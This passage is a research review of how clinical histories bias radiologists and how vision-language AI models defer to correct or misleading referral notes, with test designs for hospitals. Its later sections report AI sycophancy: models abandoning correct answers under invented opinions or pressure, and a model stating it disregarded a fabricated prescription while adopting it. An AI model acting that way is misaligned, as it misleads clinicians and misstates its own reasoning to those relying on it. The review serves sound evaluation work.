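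### When the history raises expectations

A history can change a reading by making disease seem more or less likely, even if it names no finding. Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, gave 33 radiologists the same 47 chest X-rays, ten of which contained a nodule. For each viewing, the researchers described the patients as people with previous cancer or as visa applicants, or gave no history. Each radiologist read the set under two of these three conditions.

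Ten radiologists read the films under both the cancer and the visa descriptions. Their median specificity was 0.54 under the cancer description and 0.70 under the visa description. With 37 normal films, that is about six more false alarms per reader under the cancer description. One radiologist cleared 27 of the normal films under the visa description but only eight under the cancer description. Sensitivity did not change significantly, so the cancer description did not clearly help the radiologists detect more abnormal films.

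The result is suggestive but fragile, because it was the only significant one (P = 0.02) among the researchers' nine comparisons. If the descriptions had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in six chance of at least one result that strong. Specificity was also no lower under the cancer description than with no history. In an earlier experiment described by Littlefair and colleagues, Reed and colleagues told 22 radiologists that 9, 15 or 22 of 30 films contained nodules, when the true number was always 15. The radiologists' accuracy hardly changed, but they spent longer on each film when they expected more disease.

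Egglin and Feinstein (1996) called this kind of influence context bias. According to Zhianpour and Janghorbani, they showed that the context in which radiologists read images significantly influenced the diagnosis, even without spectrum bias or verification bias, two common faults of diagnostic studies. Spectrum bias occurs when a study's patients are more obviously sick or more obviously healthy than those in practice. Verification bias occurs when the test result affects which patients have their diagnosis confirmed.

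In mammography, expectations seem to cause errors in both directions. The University of Washington press release *Interpreting mammograms* (1996) describes a study that Elmore and colleagues published the following year. An alerting history led radiologists to order additional tests for women who did not have cancer. A history with nothing alarming falsely reassured radiologists, and they missed some cancers as a result. These two effects do not justify the headline's broad claim that radiologists are less accurate when they know the history. The researchers wanted radiologists to have the history in every case, but suggested looking at the mammogram first.

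### Why the results conflict

Many of the experiments are too small to support firm conclusions. Castillo and colleagues gave the studies they reviewed a median quality score of four out of nine, and most had fewer than ten readers. An experiment of that size can miss a moderate benefit, or show one that doesn't exist because of a few unusual readers.

Radiologists may also remember the images. In the McNeil and Song experiments, the reading without a history always came first, so the second reading could have benefited from practice or memory as well as from the history. Von Kummer's readers saw the same scans again after only 30 minutes, and someone who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Rickett and Sarwar avoided most of this problem by waiting six months and giving the extra information for half the images in each session, so their results deserve more weight.

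Some histories contain the answer. Doubilet and Herman's suggestive histories pointed to abnormalities that the researchers knew were there, and Song's readers had the patient's chart as well as the request. Such information could make a radiologist's answers more accurate without improving how they read the image. This also helps explain why Loy and Irwig found smaller benefits from real histories than from constructed ones. Clinicians do not yet know the diagnosis when they order a scan, so an experiment in which every hint is correct tests notes that are more accurate than those in any hospital.

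The reference standard can also favour readers who are given the history. In many studies, a reading counts as correct if it agrees with the original report in the patient's record. Suppose a radiologist saw "likely pneumonia" on the request and reported a faint haze as infection, when it was only an overlapping shadow. In a later experiment, a reader who sees the same film with the same note makes the same mistake and is marked correct. Another reader, who sees the film without the note, calls it normal and is marked wrong. The note then appears to improve accuracy, although it misled both the original radiologist and the reader who saw it.

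*Impact of clinical history on chest radiograph interpretation* (2013) criticises earlier studies for treating agreement with other radiologists as accuracy. Radiologists often disagree about pneumonia, and only an invasive test such as a lung biopsy could settle the diagnosis. The researchers measured consistency instead. Six radiologists read chest X-rays of 100 children with suspected pneumonia, first without a history and then, six months later, with one. The history had little effect on how often they agreed about an alveolar infiltrate, the cloudy patch most typical of bacterial pneumonia.

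Each radiologist nevertheless changed their mind about whether there was an infiltrate on 6 to 19 of the 100 films. With the history, three became more likely to report an infiltrate and two became less likely. On the film of a three-year-old boy with a cough, difficulty breathing and crackling sounds at the base of the left lung, the history led four radiologists to add an infiltrate and another to withdraw one. An experiment can therefore find no average effect even when the history changes many individual reports.

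Comparisons from routine work have a different weakness, because clinicians choose how much history to write. Ridley's *Inadequate history may not affect emergency radiology reads* describes a review of more than 800 emergency cases at a company that reads scans remotely. Poor histories were not associated with more errors or worse ones. Detailed histories were more common among the cases with errors, probably because clinicians write more about complicated patients and radiologists make more mistakes on them. The figures do not show that detailed histories are harmful or that poor ones are safe.

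### What carries over to AI readers

The experimental designs work better with software than with people. A tester can run an AI system on the same image with a true note, a false note and no note, in any order. If the system keeps no record of earlier runs, they cannot affect later ones. Instead of four radiologists and 50 films, the tester can use thousands of images and pair each with several notes. Repeating every combination then measures how much the answers vary when nothing has changed, a control that Zhianpour and Janghorbani lacked.

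The fault in the reference standards also applies to tests of AI, where it is more dangerous. If a model has learned radiologists' deference to referral notes from the old reports used to train it, a tester who scores it against other old reports will count that deference as accuracy. Testers can avoid this by scoring the model against biopsy results, later scans or the judgement of radiologists who have not seen the note.

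The sizes of the human effects do not carry over to vision-language models. A location cue helps a radiologist partly by prompting a second look at a spot they had passed over. A model processes the whole image anyway, so the same cue might help it less, or might only make it more likely to report something at that spot. Sarwar's experiment would distinguish these outcomes, because the first would leave sensitivity about the same and the second would raise both sensitivity and false alarms. Context bias may also work differently. A radiologist in a cancer clinic expects cancer partly because of the other patients that day. A model that handles each request separately can get that expectation only from the text it receives or from how common the disease was in its training data.

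Direct tests of AI models are a better guide to their behavior than analogies with people, and researchers have begun to run them. In August 2026, RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* described an evaluation of ten language models on 200 text questions and 200 questions with images. The evaluation tested whether biases seen in human diagnosis also affect the models.

The six radiologists who read the children's X-rays responded to the histories in different directions, so a second radiologist had some chance of catching the first one's mistakes. But if a hospital group installs one model at every site, the same misleading phrase will tend to push its readings the same way everywhere, and running the model a second time offers much less protection than a second radiologist.

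## Findings missed because the note asked about something else

A referral note can lead to an incomplete report without suggesting anything false. In the kidney stone case that Onder and colleagues described, stones were a reasonable concern, but the radiologist overlooked a colon cancer. Such omissions can happen in two ways. In satisfaction of search, detecting one abnormality makes the reader less likely to report another. A reader may also report only what the clinician asked about, and so omit an abnormality even when it is the only one on the scan. The first effect depends on the image and the second on the note, so an experimenter can separate them by changing either the image or the note and keeping the other fixed.

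### After the first abnormality

The name "satisfaction of search" comes from a 1960s theory that a radiologist who had found one abnormality felt satisfied with the explanation and stopped looking, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021). Nobody tested the theory for about 30 years.

*Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) compared radiologists' readings of the same chest films with and without a simulated lung nodule. Some of the films already showed another abnormality. Only the nodule differed, so any change in how often radiologists reported the other abnormality must have come from the nodule or from chance. Radiologists were clearly less accurate at detecting the other abnormalities when the nodule was present.

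A later replication, *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015), had 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest X-rays twice, with and without an added nodule. Half the X-rays showed a test abnormality, such as a broken rib, a collapsed lung or gallstones. This time the nodule made no difference to detection accuracy as measured by the ROC curve (P = .93), but it made the radiologists reluctant to report anything else (P < .001), so they reported fewer real abnormalities and raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers reanalysed two of the older film experiments with modern methods, they found the same reluctance and a loss of accuracy.

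Krupinski confirmed the shift in threshold in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*. The figures below are averages over the confidence levels that the readers used.

| Experiment | Other abnormalities reported, without and with the nodule | False alarms, without and with the nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Two older film experiments, reanalysed | 52% and 45% | 19% and 15% |
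| 2015 replication | 35% and 29% | 12% and 8% |
| Krupinski | 39% and 33% | 10% and 5% |

By the signal detection formulas, the threshold for reporting a finding (c) rose from about 0.80 to 1.00 in the 2015 replication, while discrimination (d′) stayed near 0.8 or 0.9. The report omits a broken rib whether the reader fails to detect it or detects it and holds back, but the remedies differ. Better images or training would help a reader who cannot detect the fracture, while one who holds back needs a different rule about what to report. The researchers could not explain why the loss of accuracy had disappeared, though they suggested that changes in radiologists' education and practice might be responsible.

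The evidence that radiologists stop looking is weak. In the 2015 replication, the nodule did not change how long they inspected the image. Berbaum tracked readers' eyes in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*. Readers looked for 9.4 seconds at the abnormalities they missed on films with nodules, and for 9.5 seconds at the abnormalities they detected on films without nodules. Adamo and colleagues cite one radiology experiment in which readers spent less time on films with several abnormalities, but those readers had at most 30 seconds and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials.

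Early stopping has more support outside radiology. In an artificial task modelled on medical image reading, *Satisfaction of search* found that people who missed a second target tended to have ended their search early. This association does not establish that a longer search would have found the target. Adamo and colleagues also discuss the theories that a first target primes people to look for similar ones, and that it takes up attention and memory they need to find the next. In a simulated baggage-screening task, people missed the second item more often when it differed from the first, but they still missed some when the two were identical, so priming cannot be the whole explanation.

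These doubts apply to a widely used statistic from the US Army series that Brady reports, in which doctors attributed 22% of the errors to satisfaction of search, which they defined as failing to continue looking after a first abnormality. Reviewers at a case conference can see that a radiologist reported one abnormality and missed another, but not whether the first caused the radiologist to miss the second. The 22% is better read as the share of errors with this pattern, whatever the cause.

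Attempts to prevent the effect have had mixed results. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (2000), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues asked 20 readers to describe aloud what they were looking at, and the nodule no longer reduced the area under the ROC curve. But that area would not show a shift in the readers' threshold for reporting an abnormality. In *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, Berbaum measured the threshold too, and readers who worked through a spoken checklist were as reluctant as before to report further abnormalities.

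Computer prompts did not help either. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, the prompts always marked the nodule and gave no false alarms, but the area under the curve for other abnormalities still fell from 0.68 to 0.65 when a nodule was present. A hospital should therefore not expect an accurate nodule detector to prevent missed findings elsewhere on the film.

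### Looking at a finding without noticing it

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while focused on another task. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

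The task alone was enough to make these radiologists miss the gorilla, without a first abnormality to distract them. But a gorilla is not a medical finding. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists train to detect incidental findings (those that may matter to the patient but are not the target of the examination) and may have search strategies for them. The 83% miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a radiologist looking for nodules would miss a broken rib.

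In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) count a miss as inattentional blindness only if the object was entirely unexpected, the main task did not require people to detect it, and researchers measured directly whether people noticed it. Many of the medical experiments they reviewed did not fully meet these conditions. If a radiologist is looking for a fracture but has also been told to report any other abnormality, missing a tumour is a serious error but not inattentional blindness, because the radiologist should have given some attention to the possibility of a tumour.

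Garg and colleagues, whose study Hults and colleagues summarise, made a comparison more useful for routine work. They used the MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients, so detection rose from 65% to about 93%. This shows that a reader may overlook a lesion in a routine reading but find it when asked to look for it. Since every patient had lesions, the comparison could not show whether the instruction also produced false alarms in healthy patients.

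### Reporting only what the clinician asked

Two small studies measured how the clinician's question affects the report. In the feeding-tube study mentioned earlier, by Cohen and Ellett (2012), reports gave the position of the tube's tip 95% of the time when the request asked about it and 31% of the time when it didn't. According to the counts in Castillo and colleagues, the 95% is based on 141 cases, but the 31% is four cases out of 13. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 58%, though even 58% is far below 95%.

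The two groups add up to 154, the number of reports in that study with separate description and impression sections. The impression is the short conclusion that busy clinicians read first. Cohen and Ellett were apparently counting whether the impression gave the tip's position, so some of the nine reports counted as lacking it may have given it in the description. The result is better evidence that findings the note didn't ask about are left out of the impression than that they are left out of the whole report.

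Aubin and colleagues (2010) had six neuroradiologists, who did not know the study's purpose, interpret 79 MRI scans of the neck. In 39 of the scans, a vertebral artery, which runs through the neck bones to the brain, followed an abnormal course. A surgeon operating from the front of the neck can injure such an artery. The radiologists described the abnormality in none of these cases when the request gave only the patient's symptoms, and in all of them when it asked about the arteries.

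Becker's Spine's *Study Recommends Surgeons Ask Radiologists to Report on Vertebral Arteries in MRIs* explains that the second request also defined the abnormality. The jump from 0% to 100% therefore measures the combined effect of the question and the definition, and a question alone might have less effect. The study also does not show whether the radiologists failed to notice the arteries the first time or noticed them and thought them not worth mentioning.

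Leaving a finding out of the report is sometimes sensible. Many incidental findings need no treatment, and reporting all of them causes worry and unnecessary medical care. An unusual artery may be vital to know about before surgery but irrelevant when the patient has a stiff neck. An omission is an error when the finding would matter to the patient whatever the clinician asked, as a probable cancer would.

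### Whether AI readers do the same

A report generator has to select what to write and where to end, even though it does not tire or end a search early as a radiologist might. Developers train it on old reports, many of which radiologists wrote to answer a specific question. If those reports resembled the first set in the study by Aubin and colleagues, the generator would have no examples of the abnormal artery to learn from. It might also learn that a report with one major diagnosis rarely contains a second, unrelated one. Both effects are plausible, but there is very little direct evidence for either.

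In the closest test, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave ten models five imaging cases of low back pain in November 2025. The models included ChatGPT 5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In two cases, the clinical history conflicted with the images. The text strongly suggested the primary diagnosis, while the secondary diagnosis depended on the image. In one case, a positive blood test for the HLA-B27 marker pointed to ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The models usually named the primary diagnosis but usually missed or misidentified secondary ones. Their average score was 3.35 out of 5.

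Zhang and colleagues did not run the same two cases without the history, so their experiment cannot establish their conclusion that the models were diagnosing from the text and not the image. On the three cases that had images and no clinical history, the models scored only 1.70 out of 4, so they may have missed the secondary diagnoses because they read spinal scans badly. The scores are also ambiguous, because a model could get 3 out of 5 either for missing a secondary diagnosis or for recommending too many inappropriate treatments. The result rests on 20 answers, from ten models on two cases.

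In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) showed five models 50 difficult images with no clinical history, then classified the errors in the models' written reasoning, using examples from OpenAI's GPT-5. One image showed portal hypertension, raised pressure in the veins that feed the liver. GPT-5 focused on an artefact, a dark area in the spleen, and missed the shrunken liver and the swollen veins around the oesophagus. Datta and colleagues call this inattentional bias. It looks like satisfaction of search, but nobody tested whether GPT-5 would have recognised the liver disease without the artefact.

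Another example is closer to reporting only what the clinician asked about. A foot scan showed abnormal connections between the heel bone and two of its neighbors, the talus above it and the navicular in front. GPT-5 identified both connections in its reasoning, so it had evidently registered them, but its answer named only the one to the navicular. Datta and colleagues think the likely cause was their prompt, which demanded a single diagnosis on one line and forbade any description. They do not report how often such omissions happened, and they caution that the patterns they describe are observed tendencies, not established mechanisms.

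Neither study compared the same image with and without an indication, and no published experiment seems to have done this for incidental findings. It is not yet known whether a narrow referral note makes an AI reader omit more of these findings, how many more, or whether newer models do better than those of 2025.

### An experiment that would settle it

An experiment could combine Berbaum's added nodules with Aubin's changed requests. The tester collects chest X-rays with a confirmed rib fracture and similar ones without, then adds a simulated lung nodule to a copy of each. The model writes a full report on every version under three requests: one that only asks for a report, one that asks about a nodule and one that asks about a fracture. If the model mentions fewer fractures under the neutral request when the nodule is added, it shows satisfaction of search. If it mentions fewer fractures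 on the same images when asked about a nodule than under the neutral request, the question caused the drop.

The tester should also find out whether the model could detect the fractures it left out. Suppose its reports mention 70 of 100 fractures under the neutral request and 50 under the nodule request. The tester then does a separate run that keeps the nodule request but also asks directly whether each X-ray shows a rib fracture. If the model now identifies about 70, it could detect the missing fractures but didn't report them. If it still identifies about 50, the nodule request has probably impaired detection. Because the direct question may make the model more likely to answer yes, the tester also has to ask it about X-rays without fractures and compare how well the model distinguishes the two groups, not just how many fractures it finds.

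The experiment doesn't need to be large. If changing the request removes the fracture from 15% of reports and adds it to 5%, about 155 X-rays with fractures would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A simulated nodule that looks real to a radiologist might still look artificial to a model, so the tester should repeat part of the experiment with X-rays of patients who really have both abnormalities.

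The scoring also needs a limit on irrelevant findings, because a model that listed every calcified vessel and old scar would omit almost nothing but its reports would be of little use to the clinician. Before the test, radiologists who have not seen the requests should agree on which findings any report on the image must include. The tester should then count the required findings the model omits and the trivial ones it adds.

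## How far AI readers follow correct and incorrect notes

Most tests of AI models with clinical text measure how far a model follows the text. They reveal little about omitted findings because they score a single diagnosis per image. Correct text usually raises accuracy and misleading text lowers it, but how much misleading text lowers it depends heavily on the kind of text. An invented patient history changed almost all of one early model's correct answers to incorrect ones, while a misleading referral note with a chest X-ray lowered the overall accuracy of three leading commercial models by only one to three percentage points.

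### What correct text adds

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at the university hospital in Aachen from December 2024 to March 2025. The models read 180 images, split equally among X-rays, CT and MRI. They named the right diagnosis in 10.6% of readings from the image alone, and in 24.0% when they also received the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

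The added text did not suggest a diagnosis, so the models were using the symptoms and the patient's details. The longer prompt also included the image type (X-ray, CT or MRI) and a question about which finding supported the diagnosis. Some of the gain may have come from those additions.

The text may not have helped the models read the images. LLaVA-Med, a biomedical model, got four of the 180 diagnoses right from the image alone and 34 with the text. Since it did so poorly with images alone, it was probably inferring a likely disease from the complaint. Von der Stück and colleagues could not confirm this because they did not test the text without the image, but they noticed that all the models often gave symptoms more weight than image features when explaining a diagnosis. Adding the text also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

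A supervisor would struggle to spot this from the models' explanations. Two radiologists judged that 96% of Gemini 2.0's descriptions fitted its diagnosis, whether or not the findings were in the image. Yet with clinical context, Gemini still invented findings or misidentified the scan in 43% of cases. A description that fits the diagnosis therefore doesn't show that the finding exists, and somebody has to look at the image.

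In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4V Turbo, an early OpenAI vision-language model, on 945 image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with five possible answers. The model scored 37% with the image alone, 48% with the text alone and 63% with both. It scored higher with the text than with the image, but adding the image to the text still raised its score by 15 points.

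A history adds much less once a radiologist has described the image. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* (2026) used reports on 301 patients with liver, lung or breast disease that pathologists had confirmed after surgery. Three language models received the written findings without the images, then the main complaint or history, and finally the key laboratory results. From the first step to the last, correct diagnoses rose from 205 to 212 for DeepSeek-R1, from 208 to 211 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 205 to 208 for GPT-4o.

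The liver cases improved most, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 68.3% to 76.2%, but no gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On lung disease, GPT-4o did best with no history. The radiologists wrote the findings during routine work and had probably seen the requests, so the history may already have influenced the text that the models received. The history could therefore still be useful to a model that reads the image itself.

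The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), published by that radiology model's developer, describes a case in which three competing models read a chest X-ray with and without the clinical history. Without the history, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 all mistook cancer that had spread to both lungs for pneumonia or COVID-19. With it, Gemini and Claude identified the cancer, but GPT-5.4 still reported pneumonia. GPT-5.4 failed to use relevant information, which is the opposite mistake to deference. A single case chosen by a competitor can't show how common either outcome is.

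### Invented colleagues and invented histories

Buckley and colleagues tested how much wrong text harms accuracy, using 348 quizzes that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone. When they added a suggestion from a fictional colleague who favoured a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's diagnosis 68% of the time. In a separate trial, they added a short patient history, written by GPT-4, that pointed to a wrong disease, and accuracy fell to 6.8%.

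The starting figure of 100% exaggerates both falls. GPT-4V often alternated between two answers when the researchers repeated a question, so it would have got some of the 348 wrong even with no added text. But random changes would have spread across all the wrong options, and only 5% of the answers were wrong options that the colleague had not suggested.

Many of the quiz images probably fit more than one diagnosis, so a reader who believed the invented history would also have had good reason to change some answers. The clearest failures are those in which the image showed which diagnosis was correct. Buckley and colleagues give one example in which the image finding was obvious, but the model chose the wrong suggestion every time.

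### Misleading referral notes on chest X-rays

In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) ran the closest test to a real referral, using ten models and 240 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed one target finding and chose a plausible wrong one. The radiologist then rewrote three texts to point to the wrong finding: the indication (the referral note), the report on an earlier X-ray, and a preliminary note on the current one. Details such as location and severity stayed the same. The models chose one of 12 labels, including pneumonia, fracture and no finding, first from the image alone and then with each text.

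Lee and colleagues report a switch-to-wrong rate, the share of correct image-only answers that become wrong once the model receives the added context. They also count errors that match the finding a misleading text suggests. When the text is a referral note, these are note-aligned errors. The figures below are averages over the ten models.

| Misleading context | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of those errors matching the suggested finding |
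|---|---|---|
| Indication | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Another patient's earlier X-ray | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow in the wrong place | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The errors that matched the suggested label are the best evidence that the models followed the text. If the errors had spread evenly over the 11 wrong labels, about 9% would have matched. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* also found that text can override a chest X-ray.

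Misleading images changed many answers but rarely steered them towards the suggested finding. The cues may explain part of the difference, because an arrow marks a place without naming a disease, and Lee and colleagues did not check whether the visual cues alone could suggest the wrong finding. Images can steer a model in other settings. In *Trick-or-Treat* (2026), three leading models described synthetic clinical photographs with and without a real X-ray beside them. In the examples given, adding the X-ray led a model to describe abnormalities that were not in the photograph but fitted the X-ray's diagnosis.

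The 78.1% figure comes from preliminary notes, which are draft readings of the same X-ray. It does not apply to referral notes, which record what a doctor suspected before the X-ray was taken. A draft reading deserves far more trust than a referral note, so following one may be sensible even when the researchers have made the draft wrong, as they did here.

Even the 45.6% overstates the effect of the misleading indications, because 31.3% of correct answers also became wrong when the models received the patient's real indication. The real indications did not always point to the target finding, and some of the labels overlap. For example, a model might answer "lung opacity" from the image and change to "pneumonia" when the indication mentions a cough and fever. If the radiologist chose opacity as the target, this counts as a switch from correct to wrong, though the new answer may only be more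 specific.

The switch-to-wrong rate also leaves out the wrong answers that the text put right. Overall accuracy on all 240 X-rays includes both.

| Model | Image alone | Real indication | Misleading indication | Misleading preliminary note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 37.1% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 31.7% | 20.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 30.8% | 25.8% | 10.4% |
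| Average of all ten models | 23.7% | 29.9% | 18.2% | 9.3% |

On average, a real indication raised accuracy by about six percentage points, and a misleading one lowered it by between five and six. Giving the models the indication would therefore raise their overall accuracy on these X-rays as long as fewer than about half of the indications were misleading. For the three commercial models in the table, that limit is about three-quarters.

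That result is better for referral notes than the headline rates suggest, but it weights all errors equally. A wrong answer that matches the doctor's suspicion is more dangerous than a random one because the doctor has little reason to question the report.

### How far to trust the chest X-ray results

All these accuracies are very low. Random guessing among 12 labels would be right 8.3% of the time, which is what Llama 3.2 scored from the image alone. All 20 of its correct answers may have been luck, so we can't infer deference from their loss. GPT-5.5 had 73 correct answers, and about 15 of those were luck if it guessed evenly among the labels whenever it couldn't recognise the finding. Models that can barely read the image may also follow the text more than better models would.

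The format was also artificial. The models had to reply with a single letter and could not abstain, whereas a model writing a full report could mention both the target finding and the doctor's suspicion. Lee and colleagues set the commercial models to minimal reasoning. They ran each model only once per question, so the results do not separate the effect of the text from ordinary variation between runs.

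One radiologist chose the findings and wrote the misleading texts. A second radiologist reviewed 51 of the cases, confirmed the target finding in 43 and judged the wrong finding plausible in 31. They also agreed that all 51 misleading texts pointed to the intended wrong finding, so the texts suited the experiment, even if a radiologist would have found some of the suggestions implausible.

Lee and colleagues also tried different instructions on the 73 X-rays that GPT-5.5 had read correctly. Telling the model that the image was the primary evidence made no clear difference. Telling it to prefer the image over conflicting context reduced the switch-to-wrong rate from 54.8% to 37.0% for misleading earlier reports, and from 76.7% to 41.1% for misleading preliminary notes.

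They list the misleading indication among the texts in this pilot but give no result for it, so the new instruction's effect on referral notes is unknown. They also did not retest the correct texts with that instruction. It may have led the model to weigh conflicts better, or only to discount text in general, which would lose the benefit of accurate notes.

### Who makes the suggestion, and when

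*EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 2,122 medical images with multiple-choice questions. Each question included a wrong opinion from a patient, a medical student or a physician. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the wrong opinion in 59% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 46%.

Those figures include cases in which the model would have chosen the same wrong answer anyway. GPT-4.1 changed its answer in 51% of cases and Claude in 37%. The researchers also used only prompts that had misled models in preliminary trials. The rates therefore come from a deliberately hard test, and ordinary hospital notes should be less persuasive.

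Yuan and colleagues conclude that models are especially susceptible to authority, including confident physicians. Their figures support this for several of the smaller open models but not for OpenAI's. GPT-4.1 adopted the wrong opinion in 50% of cases when it came from an overconfident physician and in 63% when it came from a patient relying on online information. GPT-4o did so in 46% and 61% of cases, respectively. The wording changed along with the speaker, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the speaker's status.

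Models adopted wrong opinions more often in the specialties where they were less accurate. GPT-4.1 did so in 27% of neurosurgery cases and 87% of obstetrics and gynaecology cases. Some of this is reasonable, since a reader who has trouble interpreting an image should rely more on someone else's opinion. But in those specialties, the model's own reading is also less likely to correct a wrong opinion.

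The timing of a suggestion also matters. GPT-4.1 readily accepted wrong opinions included with the question, but when the researchers challenged its wrong answers and supplied the right ones, it corrected only 17% of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash corrected 96%. A model's response to correction therefore does not reliably predict how it will treat a note it receives before answering.

Many tests of medical sycophancy examine what a model does after it has answered. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) used 60 image questions from the Italian state examination for physicians. After a model answered, they told it that three specialists agreed on a different option. One leading model, which the researchers do not name, abandoned 94.4% of its answers. A second, tested on 38 of the questions, abandoned 34.2%. The first abandoned its answers about as often when the researchers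 replaced the medical image with a blank one, so how often a model kept its answers did not indicate whether they came from the image.

In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) pressured four small open models for up to ten rounds, with and without a fabricated prescription, and the models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers. Adding the prescription raised this rate from 45.9% to 89.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B under one script, but lowered it from 77.7% to 50.9% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B under another. In some replies, the model wrote that the prescription did not change what the scan showed, then adopted the prescription's answer anyway. An AI may therefore write in a draft report that it has disregarded the clinical suspicion when it has not.

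These rates measure sycophancy rather than deference to notes, so they matter most for a system that lets clinicians discuss a report with the AI.

### Differences between models and kinds of text

Models that read the same images may respond very differently to accompanying text. Researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on 265 photographs of the retina, presented alone, with clinical data, and with synthetic data that could conflict with the image. Gemini 3 changed its clinical recommendation in 52.4% of cases when it received synthetic data, while GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 largely kept theirs.

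Keeping an answer despite a misleading note is useful only if the answer is good. GPT-5.2 graded diabetic eye disease correctly in 72.2% of cases, so its stability there is encouraging. On the glaucoma task in the same experiment, accuracy was about 76%, but the models' agreement with the reference standard was little better than chance. This can happen when a model gives nearly every patient the same answer, in which case it would resist every misleading note but be useless for finding disease.

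Accurate text can also mislead a model when it describes diseases in general rather than the patient. Shi and Tong (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model*, tested a Qwen model on smartphone photographs of scans from 42 patients with bone tumours or similar lesions. In one arm, the software added passages from a radiology textbook and cancer guidelines. These passages cut the number of correct first diagnoses from 12 to 6 when the prompt told the model to act as a radiologist, but made no significant difference when the role was an orthopaedic oncologist.

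The result comes from so few patients that it needs repeating. It is still a reason to test a system with the exact prompt and retrieved text that the hospital will use, because a system that does well with a short referral note may do worse once the software adds several pages of reference material.

The newest models Lee and colleagues tested were available in May 2026. No comparable test with referral notes seems to have been published for models released since August 2026. The studies also relied on past cases, quizzes and benchmarks, so they do not show how often an AI system in routine use repeats a doctor's mistaken suspicion.

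### Which comparisons with radiologists are fair

The 45.6% switch-to-wrong rate for models can't be compared directly with the 24% of readings that changed when Zhianpour and Janghorbani gave radiologists a false history, so the two figures don't show that models are twice as easy to mislead. The 24% is a share of all readings and includes any change of diagnosis, while the 45.6% is a share of the correct readings and includes only changes to a wrong answer. The radiologists read brain scans and gave diagnoses in their own words, while the models read chest X-rays and used 12 fixed labels. Neither experiment measured how many answers would have changed anyway.

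Buckley and colleagues also report that GPT-4V did better on quiz questions with longer text, while human respondents did not. This is weak evidence that people make no use of the clinical history, because the respondents had the text for every question and the longer questions may have been harder. Experiments that showed the same radiologists the same images with and without a history usually found that the history helped.

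*Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis* is a more useful comparison because it measured how much images helped both physicians and models. Physicians' accuracy rose from about 40% with text alone to 79% with images, while GPT-4o's rose from 71% to 85% and Claude Sonnet 3.5's from 60% to 67%. GPT-4o had less room to improve, but images also eliminated a smaller share of its errors, about half compared with nearly two-thirds for physicians. These models are old. Because the text was correct, the results show how well they used images but not how easily a note could mislead them.

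It is safer to compare the direction of radiologists' and models' errors than their size. Babcook and colleagues found that radiologists reported more signs of bronchiolitis when the history suggested it, and Lee and colleagues found that models' new errors also tended to match the finding in the misleading note. The sizes are harder to compare because the experiments used different kinds of images. Babcook's team paired false histories with equivocal films, on which a history should carry more weight. Lee's team used X-rays with a finding that a radiologist had confirmed, so radiologists might have dismissed many of the notes given to the models.

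The AI tests also used only invented wrong notes, while Leslie and colleagues studied mistakes that doctors make in real requests. Real mistakes may be vaguer than a text written to mislead, or harder to detect because they fit the rest of the patient's history. A fair comparison would give radiologists and models the same images and real notes, including the wrong ones, and let both write ordinary reports. No published study seems to have done this, so a hospital can't yet tell whether an AI reader is easier to mislead than the radiologists who would check its work.

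## Testing an AI reader for deference to the note

A hospital can test how much its AI reader defers to referral notes by running a few hundred past scans through it several times, changing only the note each time. Most of the work is choosing the cases and writing the notes, and published tests have made mistakes in both.

### Choosing the cases

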